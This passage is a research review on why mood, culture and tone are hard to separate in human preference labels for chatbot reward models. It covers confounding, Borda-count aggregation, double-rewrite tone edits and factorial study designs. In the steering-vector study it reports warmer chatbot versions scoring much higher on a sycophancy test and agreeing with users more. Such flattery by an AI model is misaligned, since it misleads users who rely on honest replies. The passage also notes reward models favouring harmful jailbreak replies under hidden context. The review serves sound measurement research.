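Respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water had. One, Alison, supported an opposition candidate who had promised to address the problem and was likely to win. Another, Moses, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. The researchers replaced each respondent's self-rating with where it fell among their ratings of the five people. Someone who gave themselves 3 and Moses 4 would now rank below someone who gave themselves 2 and Moses 1. This reversed the difference between the countries, partly because 40% of Chinese respondents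 had rated their own say lower than Moses's.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the imaginary people. It would fail if some respondents required more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate Alison that way. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of the same quality in each description, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought about influence through elections and others about influence through personal connections.

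Researchers could adapt the method by asking raters how warm several fixed replies are, from curt to effusive, and then seeing where their rating of a new reply falls among those ratings. Response consistency seems plausible here, because raters would be judging replies each time. Vignette equivalence is more doubtful. If Americans find an uplifting message of condolence warm and Germans find it evasive, that message can't serve as a common reference point. The method is even less suitable for measuring how much people like a reply, because no reply is equally likeable to everyone.

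### Few tests of chatbot ratings

Researchers have tested measurement invariance across countries for questionnaires about people's attitudes to AI and confidence in using it, but rarely for judgements of what chatbots write. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports invariance across gender for a questionnaire about trust in language models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies simple checks of this kind to language models' bias scores in different languages, not to human ratings. No published study seems to have tested whether people's ratings of individual chatbot responses are invariant across cultures.

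Without such tests, differences between countries are hard to interpret. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Among the 1,343 who had done so, Britons and Americans gave the highest average ratings for trust, benefits and use, and the Dutch gave the lowest. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, education and religion. The researchers acknowledge that a tendency to agree with survey statements and other cultural habits may partly explain the differences.

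The share of people who had used chatbots for emotional support is a rough check on the ratings that doesn't depend on a five-point scale. It was 59% in Britain and 21% in the Netherlands, which fits the ratings. But it was 49% in Spain and 32% in the United States, although Americans gave higher ratings than Spaniards. This mismatch doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, because use and approval can differ for many reasons, including access to other support.

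## Why can emotional and cultural influences not simply be separated out?

Suppose a developer finds that raters in a low mood choose warm replies more often, and wants to remove that influence from the labels. To estimate how much the mood adds to the appeal of warmth and subtract it, the developer has to know what the same raters would have chosen in a different mood. The labels show only what they chose in the mood they were in. Removing the influence of culture or tone raises the same problem.

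### What would the rater have chosen otherwise?

Medical researchers can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Statisticians call the patient's results with and without the drug potential outcomes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to preference labels. The prompt and two replies a rater sees are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Each rater has a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of replies they could have seen, but researchers observe only a few of these outcomes.

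The observed choices reveal the average potential outcomes if three conditions hold:

- The recorded label is the choice the rater would make on seeing that prompt and those replies (consistency).
- Nothing unrecorded affects both what raters see and how they choose (no unobserved confounding).
- Every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing (positivity).

No dataset can cover every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with a weaker condition. They assume that raters respond to a limited set of hidden features, such as topic, length, style and accuracy, so the data only has to include the combinations of these features. If warmth and topic were the only features that mattered, labels for warm and plain replies to emotional and factual prompts would be enough to predict choices between new replies. But the reward model has to infer from the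 text which features matter, and it may learn to reward length when raters cared about completeness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Researchers with data from several settings can sometimes manage without meeting all of them.

### When users write their own prompts

Many preference labels come from people who judge replies to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like detailed replies more than other users do. A developer who doesn't know which raters are experts can't tell whether they liked the jargon because it suited the topic or because it suited them.

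A numerical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose two equally large groups use a chatbot and write equally many prompts. People in group S like sympathy and choose the warm reply 80% of the time, whatever the prompt is about. People in group F want facts and choose it 30% of the time, again whatever the prompt is about. Group S writes 90% of its prompts about feelings, and group F writes 10% of its prompts about them. Warm replies then win this often:

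Emotional prompts: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

Factual prompts: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

The type of prompt has no effect on anyone's choice, but a developer who can't see the groups will conclude that people want warmth when they discuss feelings and dislike it when they ask for facts. If the developer had assigned prompts to raters at random, each type of prompt would have had equal numbers of raters from both groups, and warm replies would have won 55% of the time for each type.

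The 75% figure is still a good forecast as long as the same people keep writing the same prompts, but it is a poor guide for a developer deciding how to answer a particular person. Someone from group F who writes about a bereavement would get the warm reply, but would choose the plain one 70% of the time.

Recording each person's group would solve the problem here, because the developer could see that group S chooses warmth 80% of the time on both types of prompt. It would not help if group S wrote only about feelings and group F wrote only factual questions, a situation statisticians call a lack of overlap. Warm replies would then win 80% of the time on emotional prompts and 30% on factual ones, and the developer would see the same result if the groups had identical tastes and only the type of prompt mattered.

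Real groups seem to overlap much more than S and F. Kirk and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as age, gender, religion and region of birth predicted what PRISM participants wrote about. After controlling for the type of conversation participants chose, they found that 11% of the estimated relationships were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The topic also affected which models did well. Zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

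Confounding is therefore possible in PRISM, but people from different backgrounds often asked similar things. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the mix of backgrounds was at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. The prompts in one cluster, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Participants still preferred different replies when their prompts were the same, so differences in topic can't explain all the variation in preferences. Mood may be more closely tied to prompts than identity is, since people in distress often write about what distresses them, but this analysis didn't cover mood.

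### A test with two objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how confounding affects reward models, using comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Some comparisons record which reply was more helpful, and others which was more harmless. The prompts also differ between the two groups, because raters looking for harmful replies tried to provoke them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had added synthetic labels in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), so that each pair of replies had a judgement on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

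Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons from this extended data. In one, the type of prompt matched the rater's objective only half the time, so the two were unrelated. In another, the prompt and objective always matched, as in Anthropic's original data. The researchers then tested the reward models on new matched pairs and on mismatched ones, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt meant to provoke harm.

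They compared three designs. The basic model received the objective together with the text. The two-headed model first built a single internal description of the text and then scored it separately for each objective. The adversarial model worked in the same way, but its training also discouraged the description from revealing which objective the rater had. The table shows how often each model predicted the label correctly:

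| Training prompts that matched the objective | Basic, mismatched pairs | Two-headed, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When prompt and objective always matched in the training data, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs. A developer who tested only on similar data would have missed this failure, because accuracy on matched pairs rose slightly. The adversarial design helped only when a few mismatched examples were available.

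All three models were given each rater's objective, so they failed because of a lack of overlap, not a hidden confounder. Developers who don't know their raters' objectives, moods or cultures face a harder problem. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict more sharply than the tastes of two cultures usually do, and synthetic labels may differ from human ones. The case study shows that confounding can badly damage a reward model's predictions, but its figures don't estimate the damage from mood or culture.

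### Tone and content change together

Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between raters and prompts, but not the links between the features of a text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that questions about work tend to get formal replies, so there are few informal replies for comparison.

The researchers measured the effect of such links with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on truthfulness and instruction-following. An artificial rater gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The researchers trained reward models on the rater's choices without revealing the scores, then tested them on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like those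 in the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

When two qualities go together, one response is usually better on both, so choosing it doesn't show which quality mattered. In an idealised version of the experiment, the qualities conflict in a share of pairs equal to 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation. That share is 50% when ρ is 0 but only 14% when it is 0.9. The same problem would arise with warmth and helpfulness if the warmer reply were nearly always the more helpful one. More labels would help as long as some pairs still conflicted.

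*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the natural effect of a feature, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. Funny passages in film scripts also tend to express more positive emotion, so a simple comparison with unfunny passages measures the combined effect of humour and positive emotion. To isolate humour, researchers have to account for the rest of the text. Too brief a description of that text leaves out other things that influence readers, but a very detailed one almost reveals whether the passage is funny, so researchers can find few comparable passages without humour.

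Having a language model rewrite a reply may not solve this, because models often change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only a text's sentiment, but it nearly always corrected typos too, so a reward model might prefer the rewritten text for its spelling. They correct for this by comparing two rewritten versions. A similar problem could have affected the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o make its replies warmer, since only the warm versions went through that extra rewrite.

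### Mood and culture often go unrecorded

Researchers can adjust for a rater's mood or culture only if they have measured it. *PERSONA* (2024) notes that earlier preference datasets contained no information about raters, either as individuals or as members of groups. Some newer datasets, such as Community Alignment, include raters' demographics, education and political stance, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). But these details are the same for every comparison a rater makes, so they can't show changes in the rater's mood.

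Recording a rough substitute for culture, such as country, may remove little of the confounding. Suppose the developer in the earlier example records the wrong group for 20% of the people in each group. Among people recorded as S, warm replies would win 79% of the time on emotional prompts and 45% on factual ones. The false effect of the prompt would shrink only from 40 percentage points to about 33, because F writes so many more factual prompts than S that most people recorded as S who write them actually belong to F.

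### Culture can change the effect of emotion

Even a developer with accurate records of raters' mood and culture might not be able to work out how much each affected the ratings. The research on ideal affect and sympathy cards suggests that sad people in one culture may want cheering up, while sad people in another want someone to acknowledge their grief. A low mood would then make an uplifting reply more attractive to one group and less attractive to the other, so the developer couldn't correct for mood by subtracting the same effect from everyone's ratings.

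Suppose that two groups choose a warm reply this often:

| Mood | Culture 1 | Culture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 90% |

Low-spirited raters from culture 2 choose warmth 40 percentage points more often than calm raters from culture 1. If the developer changes the mood first and then the culture, mood accounts for 10 points and culture for 30. In the opposite order, culture accounts for 10 and mood for 30. Both calculations are correct, and more data would only make the percentages for the four combinations of mood and culture more precise.

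No published experiment seems to have tested how mood and culture together affect choices between AI replies. The closest evidence concerns warmth and personal relevance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments with analogies from their work or hobbies. Warmth and personal analogies each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but using both restored its persuasiveness to about the level of the version with neither. Warmth therefore reduced persuasion without the analogies and increased it with them. The study measured changes in people's confidence in the experts'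 advice, so the result may not carry over to ratings of quality.

### When controlling for warmth removes quality

The warm reply to the bereaved user says that very little has to happen this week. That sentence is both comforting and useful information about deadlines. If a developer counts it as warmth and corrects for warmth, the reply loses credit for information the user needed.

Statisticians call it over-adjustment when researchers control for something that is part of the effect they want to measure. Suppose the warm reply scores 1 point higher than the plain one. Of this, 0.4 comes from acknowledging the death and 0.6 from calming the reader, who then finds the steps easier to follow. If researchers control for how easy the steps are to follow, the estimated effect of warmth falls from 1 to 0.4. A developer deciding whether to make replies warmer needs the larger number, because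 the smaller one measures only the appeal sympathy has beyond making the steps clearer.

Sometimes the isolated effect hardly makes sense. *Text-Transport* (2023) argues that the effect of optimism without positive emotion is difficult to interpret, because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion. It would be equally odd to measure the effect of condolences without warmth. LMArena's correction for tone also risks removing part of what makes an answer good, since some answers may be better because they are kind.

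Researchers can hide culture's effect by controlling for too much. If Americans choose cheerful replies more often than raters in other countries because they value excitement more, controlling for how much each rater values excitement could make that difference disappear. But culture would still have caused the difference by influencing which feelings people value.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

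Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, what they think the question means, and the day of the week. Mood and culture fit this definition.

They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

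Suppose reply A gives the bereaved user only the steps, B adds a sentence of sympathy, and C adds a whole paragraph. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response B can get the highest score even when 60% of raters prefer response A to it. The 40% who prefer B could be people from another culture, or they could be the same kind of people as the majority, rating on a bad day. The labels would look identical in both cases, so they can't be used on their own to separate cultural influence from emotional influence.

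B wins only because C is in the data, though it may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the replies that raters see, A comes first. A developer could therefore change the winner by generating a larger share of long-winded replies, even if people's preferences stayed the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization has the same weakness, even with infinite data. In one of its examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

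The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are too rich to qualify and find the information a slight nuisance (−1), while the other 20% benefit greatly from it (+10). On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of users will prefer the response that leaves it out. They proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit. This ranking can be recovered in easier cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response.

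They also found that hidden context affected reward models trained on Anthropic's data. They tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of the prompts. A model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness labels, with nothing to show which was which, scored it higher for 25.1%.

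Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can infer from such a drop that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but not whether the cause is mood, culture or conflicting instructions.

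### What better data could overcome

More labels of the usual kind would not be enough. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice with three unknowns:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here the values are those the rater would assign after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater pays to the difference between them, and η is a habit or first impression that favours one reply. If raters choose the warm reply 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With β = 1, that could mean the warm reply is better by 1 and raters have no habit (η = 0). The replies could also be equally good, with habit alone producing the preference (η = 1), or the warm reply could be worse by 1, with a strong first impression outweighing the difference (η = 2). Collecting more labels would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out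 any of these explanations. Researchers would have to change something, for example by giving raters more time, and see whether the choices change.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps too. Shirali and colleagues found that even pairing each label with one other label from the same rater can improve training. Aiyer and Shao (2026) proved in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that researchers can recover the ranking by average benefit if each user compares the same two models on the same task several times. The number of repetitions needed grows slowly as the models get closer in quality. Arena's data from January 2024 fall far short of this, with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

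Aiyer and Shao's method estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose. Someone who picks the warm reply nine times in ten presumably cares more than someone who picks it six times in ten. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make a slight preference look strong. Tiredness or a change of mood between repetitions could have the opposite effect.

Some difficulties would remain even with ideal data:

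| Obstacle | Data that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Users write their own prompts | Prompts assigned at random | Raters may misjudge what another person wanted |
| Tone and content change together | Replies that differ in one feature | Deciding whether reassurance is tone or content |
| Mood and culture go unrecorded | Questions about both | Asking about a mood may change its influence |
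| Mood and culture interact | Enough raters in every combination | No unique share for each |
| Controlling for warmth removes quality | Measurements of how warmth affects readers | Choosing which effect of warmth to estimate |
| Raters want different things | Repeated choices by known raters | Choosing how to combine their preferences |

The problems in the last column are mostly conceptual. Better data can show that 60% of raters prefer A to B, and perhaps how strongly, but not whether a chatbot should follow the majority, the average benefit or the Borda count.

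Subtracting an influence also requires a baseline without it. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but every rater has a mood and a culture. For mood, a developer could choose calm as the baseline and ask raters to judge the replies again when they are calm. But a Brazilian rater who had grown up in Japan would have had a different language, different memories and probably different values, so it is much less clear what they would have chosen. A developer who "removes" culture from the labels has to put some group's preferences in its place, even if those are the average preferences of everyone in the dataset.

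## Which study designs and analyses can isolate one influence?

Researchers can isolate one influence on raters' choices by changing it and keeping the others the same. They can assign prompts, edit the tone of a reply and, to some extent, change a rater's mood. Because they can't assign anyone a culture, they have to recruit people from different cultures and give them the same task.

### Assigning prompts at random

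Researchers can collect prompts first and then assign them to raters at random, so that each prompt reaches a similar mix of raters. This avoids the confounding that arises when raters write their own prompts. Lin and colleagues point out that many standard language datasets were already built this way, with texts randomly assigned to outside raters.

Random assignment lets researchers measure the average effect of showing raters one prompt and pair of replies instead of another. Applying the results to ordinary users requires assuming that people judge replies to a stranger's prompt as they would judge replies to their own. That may not hold when, for example, a rater who has never lost a parent judges replies to someone who has.

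As a compromise, researchers can assign the general subject and let participants choose a topic within it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned British adults to discuss either their emotional wellbeing or UK policy with a chatbot, but let them pick from 25 topics. Differences in who chose what can therefore explain differences between topics within a subject, but not between the two subjects.

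Researchers can also ask people what they want before assigning them something at random, as Shi and colleagues did with human and AI partners. A developer could ask raters whether they would rather work on emotional or factual prompts, then assign the prompts at random. If raters chose warm replies more often on emotional prompts, whichever type they had asked for, the difference would come from the prompts. If the raters who had asked for emotional prompts chose warm replies on both types, the pattern would come from their taste.

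### Changing only the tone

If two replies differed only in tone, nothing else in the text could explain why raters preferred one of them. Language models rarely produce such a pair, because when they change a reply's tone they also tidy the text. Reber and colleagues correct for this by having the model rewrite a cold reply as a warm one, then rewrite that warm reply as a cold one. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because the model has tidied both.

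The researchers tested the method on a question whose answer they knew. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. One such review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the typos, not the vowel, had lowered the original score. As the researchers added more typos, the estimated effect of the first letter moved further from zero with single rewrites but stayed close to zero with double rewrites. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

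Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer under two conditions. The unwanted changes mustn't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score mustn't depend on the feature under study. Warmth could easily violate the first condition, because a model will probably add words to make a reply warmer and remove words to make it colder. The final pair would then differ in length as well as tone. The researchers also tested reward models rather than people, and people might react to a typo differently in a condolence message than in a tax form.

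Kirk and colleagues changed the model instead of its text, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a model warmer when added to its internal calculations and colder when subtracted. They created five versions of a chatbot by varying the vector's strength from −1 to +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different strengths. Participants found the chatbot steadily warmer as the strength rose, and its coherence didn't change significantly. On most standard tests of ability, it stayed within 2–5% of its normal performance.

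But the model's score on a sycophancy test also rose, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. The warm versions also joked more and claimed to have lived experiences. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of several traits, and some of that effect may have come from the model agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five versions every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, they rated the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3). Any halo effect on helpfulness was therefore small, unless worse advice from the warm versions cancelled it out. People found moderate warmth more appealing than the maximum. The warm versions' lead in engagingness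 shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, so a single-session study would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth.

### Repeating items and changing their order

When a rater judges the same pair twice, only the occasion changes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such repeats, as well as showing items in random order, which helps detect raters who settle for the first acceptable answer.

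Researchers can't tell why a rater changed an answer from the change alone. To test the effect of mood, they would have to alter some raters' mood before the second session and leave the others alone. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their choices without any such treatment, so altering mood would have to produce more reversals than that, or shift choices in a consistent direction.

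Raters also compare each text with those they have just read. While scoring texts again for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects should roughly average out across raters. But random order can make two raters disagree about a text because they read different texts before it. Giving everyone the same order would make the raters easier to compare, but it would also give them all the same bias.

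The order and layout of questions can also affect how people label text. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people who answered two questions on one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With a different layout and order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers rated AI responses to work tasks, shows a possible effect of position. When the responses appeared in fixed positions, the odds that a response was rated good enough fell by about 30% for each tenfold increase in the time the task took. After the researchers began randomising the positions, that drop was only about 22%. But the two sets of ratings came from different periods, so the tasks or raters may also have changed. Randomly assigning raters to fixed or randomised positions during the same period would have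 ruled that out.

### Recording mood, workload and breaks

Some possible signs of fatigue are easy to record, such as the runs of identical labels in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. With records like these, researchers can compare each rater's choices in different states:

log-odds of choosing the warm reply = a_i + b × s_it

a_i is how much rater i generally likes warmth, s_it is the rater's state at time t, such as hours worked, and b is the effect of that state. Comparing raters with themselves removes a_i, including stable influences such as culture and personality, but leaves anything that changes along with the rater's state. If distressing prompts tend to arrive late in a shift, b will include their effect too, so the prompts still have to come in random order.

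Researchers have to ask raters about their mood, and they should do so before the raters read the replies. Kirk and colleagues had people rate how pleasant and how energetic they felt before and after each emotional conversation. The warm versions left people feeling 2.5 points more positive than the cold ones. Mood recorded after a judgement may therefore partly result from the reply's tone, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. Asking might also make raters discount their mood, so researchers could ask only a random half of them and check whether the others choose differently.

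These records are observational, but a company could run an experiment by assigning breaks at random. If raters who rest after every 60 judgements choose warm replies more often than raters who rest after every 20, the longer stretches must have affected their choices, whether through tiredness, boredom or a build-up of distressing content. Giving some raters only neutral prompts would help separate these explanations. The results could replace some of the assumptions in Mortágua's simulation, where mood could change in each of three working periods a day and fatigue rose after set numbers of judgements.

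### A factorial study of story morals

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more influences in every combination, so they can see whether one changes the effect of another. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, used this design to compare how much culture and relevance matter. They took summaries of novels from 14 countries, each with a different main language, and translated each one into all 14 languages. People from each country then wrote one-sentence morals for the stories. Other people with the same backgrounds read a summary in their own language and chose the better of two morals.

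There were four kinds of human-written moral:

| Author of the moral | Written for this story | Written for another story |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's culture | Fits story and culture | Fits culture only |
| From another culture | Fits story only | Fits neither |

These make six possible pairs. When both morals fit the story, or neither does, any consistent preference should come from culture. When both fit the reader's culture, or neither does, it should come from the story. One pair compares a moral from another culture that fits the story with a moral from the reader's culture that doesn't. Wu and Piper also compared each kind of human moral with one by GPT-4o, which made ten types of comparison. They used five stories in 14 languages and collected at least three judgements of each comparison, for a minimum of 210 per type and 2,100 altogether.

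Wu and Piper showed the morals in random order. They also translated every moral into another language and then into the reader's, so that readers wouldn't prefer local morals just because they sounded more natural. They excluded about 15% of responses because the participants failed fluency or attention checks.

Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story and slightly preferred those from their own culture. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human-written moral.

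Cultural fit therefore mattered much less than fit to the story, but this result depends on how different the options were. A moral for another story could be completely irrelevant, while local and foreign morals for the same story were often much alike. In a separate analysis, Wu and Piper used software to score how similar the human-written morals were. Pairs from different languages averaged 0.42, and pairs from the same language averaged only 0.011 higher. Readers may care more about culture than the study suggests but have seen too little cultural difference to show it. Double translation may have reduced that difference further.

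The study was also too small to detect slight preferences reliably. With 210 independent judgements, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so if 55% of readers truly preferred local morals, the result could easily look like no preference. Each language contributed only about 15 judgements per type of comparison. Wu and Piper acknowledge the limited sample and note that location and fluency are incomplete indicators of culture.

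### Finding preferences in existing labels

Experimenters have to decide in advance what to vary. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead searched existing labels for features that predicted people's choices. It used seven datasets, including Arena's votes, PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's early comparisons, and removed questions with objectively correct answers.

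They first converted each response into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that summarises data with a few features at a time, on these differences. It learned 32 features per dataset and used about four to describe each difference.

A language model then used five pairs in which a feature was especially strong to describe the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 further pairs. The researchers kept the description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature.

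Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is how much more of feature j response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The weights β_j and γ measure how strongly z_j and ℓ predict the choice, and α allows for a general tendency to choose A. Including ℓ keeps a feature from seeming influential just because it is common in long responses. But the formula contains only one feature at a time, so the weight for informality could still reflect the effect of jokes that often accompany it.

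The first two steps, which don't use raters' choices, identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between responses that raters could base a choice on. The regression identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict what raters chose. In PRISM, responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied replies, they differed more in topics and values and less in style. Researchers studying formality would therefore learn more from PRISM, even though Community Alignment is much larger.

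The features predicted choices moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model trained on the same labels reached 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. They captured 93% of it on Arena, but they captured only 30% on Anthropic's data, so simple features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's raters.

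Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the strongest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. These reversals could come from differences in the prompts and responses rather than in the raters' tastes. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, where many Arena users might dislike jokes too. The Reddit responses were forum comments rather than chatbot replies. Researchers would have to show the same prompts and responses to each group to find out how much of the difference came from the raters.

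Movva and colleagues also warn that the features may not have caused the choices. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point lower chance of a reply winning, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. The raters may have disliked replies that missed the point, but a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability wherever it comes up.

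The same method can estimate how much raters disagree about a feature. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to give each rater a separate weight for each feature. They assumed that each feature's weights followed a bell curve across raters, and used its standard deviation, τ, to measure how subjective the feature was. The most subjective feature was prose instead of bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next highest. Its mean weight was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Even so, learning a rater's taste for prose from 16 of their conversations improved the AUC for predicting their other choices by only about 1%.

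A focus on emotions and empathy was among the least subjective features, with a mean of −0.02 and a τ of 0.08. Community Alignment's replies were fairly similar in style, so this doesn't mean that people agree about how warm a chatbot should be. The researchers also excluded non-English conversations, which make up most of the dataset. Among the remaining conversations, preferences for cautious advice that respected authority varied significantly by country, as did preferences for prose over templates in drafted text. The significance tests don't measure how large these differences were.

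### A design for separating tone, mood and culture

A single experiment could combine several of these methods:

| Influence | Versions | How researchers would vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Cold, polite and very warm, compared in three pairs | Edit the same reply, keeping its facts and length the same |
| Mood | Happy, sad and neutral | Randomly assign film clips |
| Culture | American, German, Japanese and Mexican | Recruit groups of similar age and education |

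This gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, or cells. All raters would judge replies to the same prompts, in random order. Beforehand, other people in each country would check that the warm replies seemed warmer and gave the same information, and that the clips had the intended effect.

Randomly assigning tone and mood would let researchers estimate their causal effects on ratings. The comparison between cultures would be weaker evidence of causation, because the groups would also differ in language and perhaps in their experience with chatbots. A film clip changes mood only briefly, so the experiment wouldn't test how months of distressing work affect raters.

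The number of judgements depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that sadness increases the share of people choosing the warmer reply by 5 percentage points more in Germany than in the United States. To measure this, researchers have to compare four cells: sad and neutral raters in each country. With n independent judgements per cell and choices split fairly evenly, the standard error is about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

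n = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,136

With 36 cells, that comes to about 113,000 judgements, more than 50 times as many as in Wu and Piper's study. A 20-point difference would require only about 7,000 judgements, but a 2-point difference would require about 706,000. Nobody knows how large the difference really is, so a sensible first step would be a pilot study with only four cells.

These totals assume that every judgement is independent. The effect of a film clip may fade within minutes, so each rater might judge only six pairs of replies, two for each comparison of tones. If a rater's judgements of the same comparison were correlated at 0.1, the experiment would need about 124,000 judgements from 20,700 raters. Inviting each rater back twice and showing a different clip each time could reduce that to about 5,600 raters, because each rater's general liking for warmth would cancel out. But returning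 raters might guess the purpose of the clips.

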